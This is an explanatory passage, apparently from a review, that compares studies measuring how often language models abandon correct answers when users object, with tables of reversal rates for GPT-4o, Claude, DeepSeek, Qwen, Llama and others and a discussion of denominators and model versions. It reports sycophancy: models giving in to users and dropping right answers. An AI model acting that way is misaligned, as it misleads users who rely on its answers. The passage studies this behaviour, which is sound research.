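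Scripted tests measure changes of answer, but researchers choose the questions and objections. In an early test, reported in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), researchers asked questions from five datasets and replied to each answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" After the assistant responded, they asked for a final answer. The result therefore depends on a question that the usual four-turn exchange doesn't include, and the assistant could apologize in m2 but return to its first answer at the end.

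The best-known overall rate comes from SycEval, in which Fanous and colleagues tested three models that are now old. The models switched between right and wrong answers in 58.19% of cases. Most of these switches corrected mistakes, with 43.52% of cases going from wrong to right and 14.66% from right to wrong.

The 14.66% is presumably a share of all cases, not of correct first answers, because it and the 43.52% add up to the overall rate, apart from rounding. In that case, at least 43.52% of the first answers were wrong and at most 56.48% were right, so the models gave up at least 26% of their correct answers (14.66 / 56.48). If exactly half of the first answers were right, the models gave up 29% of the right ones and corrected 87% of the wrong ones. The high correction rate is less impressive than it looks, because the challenges to wrong answers argued for the right answer.

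The two small models tested by Aamir and Bin Adil often abandoned correct answers when challenged and seldom corrected wrong ones. When the first answer was right, Qwen2.5-1.5B switched to a wrong one in 41.8% of cases and Llama-3.2-1B in 43.1%. When the first answer was wrong, they switched to the right one in only 12.5% and 14.0% of cases, respectively. At these rates, challenging every answer would improve accuracy only if fewer than about a quarter of the first answers were right.

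The effect of the wording also differed between the two models. Qwen gave up 49.7% of correct answers after a simple contradiction and 42.1% after the user claimed that other people disagreed. For Llama, the figures were 37.8% and 45.1%. Which model appears easier to sway therefore depends on the objection used.

Larger models can be much more stable, at least on simple mathematics. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, gave five models 2,511 solvable word problems and 2,600 that lacked the information needed to solve them. They challenged each answer in three separate ways: "Are you sure?", the same question with the model's answer repeated, and "Shouldn't it be 36?" They chose 36 because none of the solvable problems had that answer.

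The table shows the results for solvable problems. Where a cell has a range, it covers the three challenges.

| Model | First answers right | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 99.2–99.5% | About 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 98.0–98.3% | 11.8–23.5% |
| Phi-4 | 97% | 97.0–99.7% | About 5–10% |
| Mistral-7B | 85% | 63.1–92.2% | Up to 62.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 70B version | 95% | 56.6–69.1% | 62–70% |

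GPT-4o almost never abandoned a correct answer, but it rarely fixed a wrong one. The DeepSeek model corrected most of its mistakes but also gave up many correct answers. Because nearly all its first answers were right, its accuracy would fall from 95% to about 57% after "Are you sure?" Claude's correction rates of 11.8% to 23.5% are imprecise because it got only about 50 of these problems wrong and corrected roughly 6 to 12 of them.

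Small differences in wording had a large effect on Mistral-7B. It kept 63.8% of its correct answers after "Are you sure?" but 92.2% when the user's question repeated the answer. The type of problem also mattered for GPT-4o, which changed less than 1% of its correct answers to solvable problems but 10–14% of its correct judgments that a problem couldn't be solved. A model can check a sum by recalculating it, but holding to the conclusion that no answer exists may be harder.

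Reversal rates can depend as much on the length of the reply as on the objection. *Room to Reconsider* tested Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice science questions, with replies limited to either 96 or 1,024 tokens. The model abandoned 3.6% of its correct answers under both limits, but the share of mistakes it corrected rose from 21.3% to 49.6% with the longer limit. On a set of questions from many subjects, that share rose from 12.3% to 43.2%. Public logs rarely allow this comparison, because the same person doesn't receive both a short and a long reply to the same objection.

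In scripted tests, researchers also choose how common each kind of objection is. Alnasser and colleagues ran 2,310 scenarios on 14 models, which gave 32,340 replies, and varied the type and strength of the challenge. This is a good way to isolate the effect of wording. But an average over the scenarios would depend on the researchers' mix of objections, and users may write many more bare objections or many more detailed ones.

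### Comparing the figures

The table lists rates from private logs and scripted tests, and the slope from WildChat. Dates are publication years. Figures in the last column can be compared directly only within a row, and only if the test conditions were the same.

| Source | Denominator | Unit measured | Models | Date | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bisbee and colleagues, public logs | 7,674 observations | Change in ChatGPT's political wording per one-point change in the user's | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 families | 2026 | 0.32 |
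| Anthropic, private logs | Guidance conversations with pushback | Conversations containing sycophancy | Claude, March–April 2026 | 2026 | 18% |
| Fanous and colleagues, scripted | All challenged answers | Changes in correctness, either way | Three older models | 2025 | 58.19% |
| Fanous and colleagues, scripted | All challenged answers | Changes from right to wrong | Three older models | 2025 | 14.66% |
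| Aamir and Bin Adil, scripted | Challenges to correct answers | Changes to a wrong answer | Qwen2.5-1.5B; Llama-3.2-1B | 2026 | 41.8%; 43.1% |
| Lachenmaier and colleagues, scripted | Correct answers to solvable problems | Correct answers lost | GPT-4o; DeepSeek-R1 distilled | 2026 | 0.5–0.8%; 30.9–43.4% |
| *Room to Reconsider*, scripted | Correct multiple-choice answers | Correct answers lost | OLMo-2 7B, full replies | 2026 | 19.7% |
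| Kim and colleagues, scripted | All first diagnoses | Diagnoses changed after one challenge | GPT-4o | 2026 | 26.4% |
| Baez and colleagues, scripted | Factual replies with a clear outcome | Replies in which the model gave in | Gemma; Llama | 2026 | 74.0%; 33.6% |

GPT-4o appears twice. Its reversal rate was less than 1% in a test that challenged its correct answers to simple mathematics problems, and 26.4% in one that challenged all its medical diagnoses, including any that were wrong. The gap may therefore reflect differences between the tests rather than inconsistent behavior. Averaging the two rates would give about 14%, which isn't accurate for either test.

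The same exchanges can produce very different reversal rates, depending on which reversals are counted and which denominator is used. Suppose users contest 100 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, and an assistant reverses 10 of the correct answers and 60 of the wrong ones. It has reversed 35% of all contested answers, 10% of the correct ones and 60% of the wrong ones. Reversals of correct answers make up 5% of all contested answers. The table contains several of these kinds of rate.

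Weighting the studies by size wouldn't solve the problem, because Lachenmaier and colleagues collected 76,665 replies to challenges, and a weighted average would mostly describe mathematics word problems. The WildChat result is a slope, so it can't be averaged with percentages. A fair comparison between two models needs the same contested answers, the same objections and the same labels, or at least a good estimate of how those differ.

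### Older logs and current models

A reversal rate from today's public logs would describe models that most people no longer use. LMSYS-Chat-1M ends in 2023 and ShareChat in October 2025, and the newest model in WildChat-4.8M is GPT-4.1-mini, as Potts and Sudhof report in *A paradox of AI fluency*. None of these collections can include Claude Opus 4.7, whose sycophancy rate in relationship guidance was about half its predecessor's in Anthropic's replay.

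Newer models could also have a different reversal rate even if they respond to objections in the same way. The assistant in the last example reverses 10% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, so its reversal rate is 35% if half of its contested answers are wrong. A newer model with the same habits would have a rate of 20% if only a fifth of its contested answers were wrong. Potts and Sudhof's rerun suggests that newer models make fewer mistakes, but users may also ask them harder questions, so the share of contested answers that are wrong could rise or fall.

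*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that ChatGPT-5 disagreed with users more and was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o in the chat interface, though ChatGPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn.

A model's name may not be enough to identify what researchers tested. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* also tested both models through the API, the developer interface, in early October 2025. The results for ChatGPT-4o roughly matched those from another benchmark in mid-August, but the pattern for ChatGPT-5 was the opposite. OpenAI may have changed the model, or the tests may have differed in some other way. Studies of reversals should therefore report the date and interface along with the model's name.
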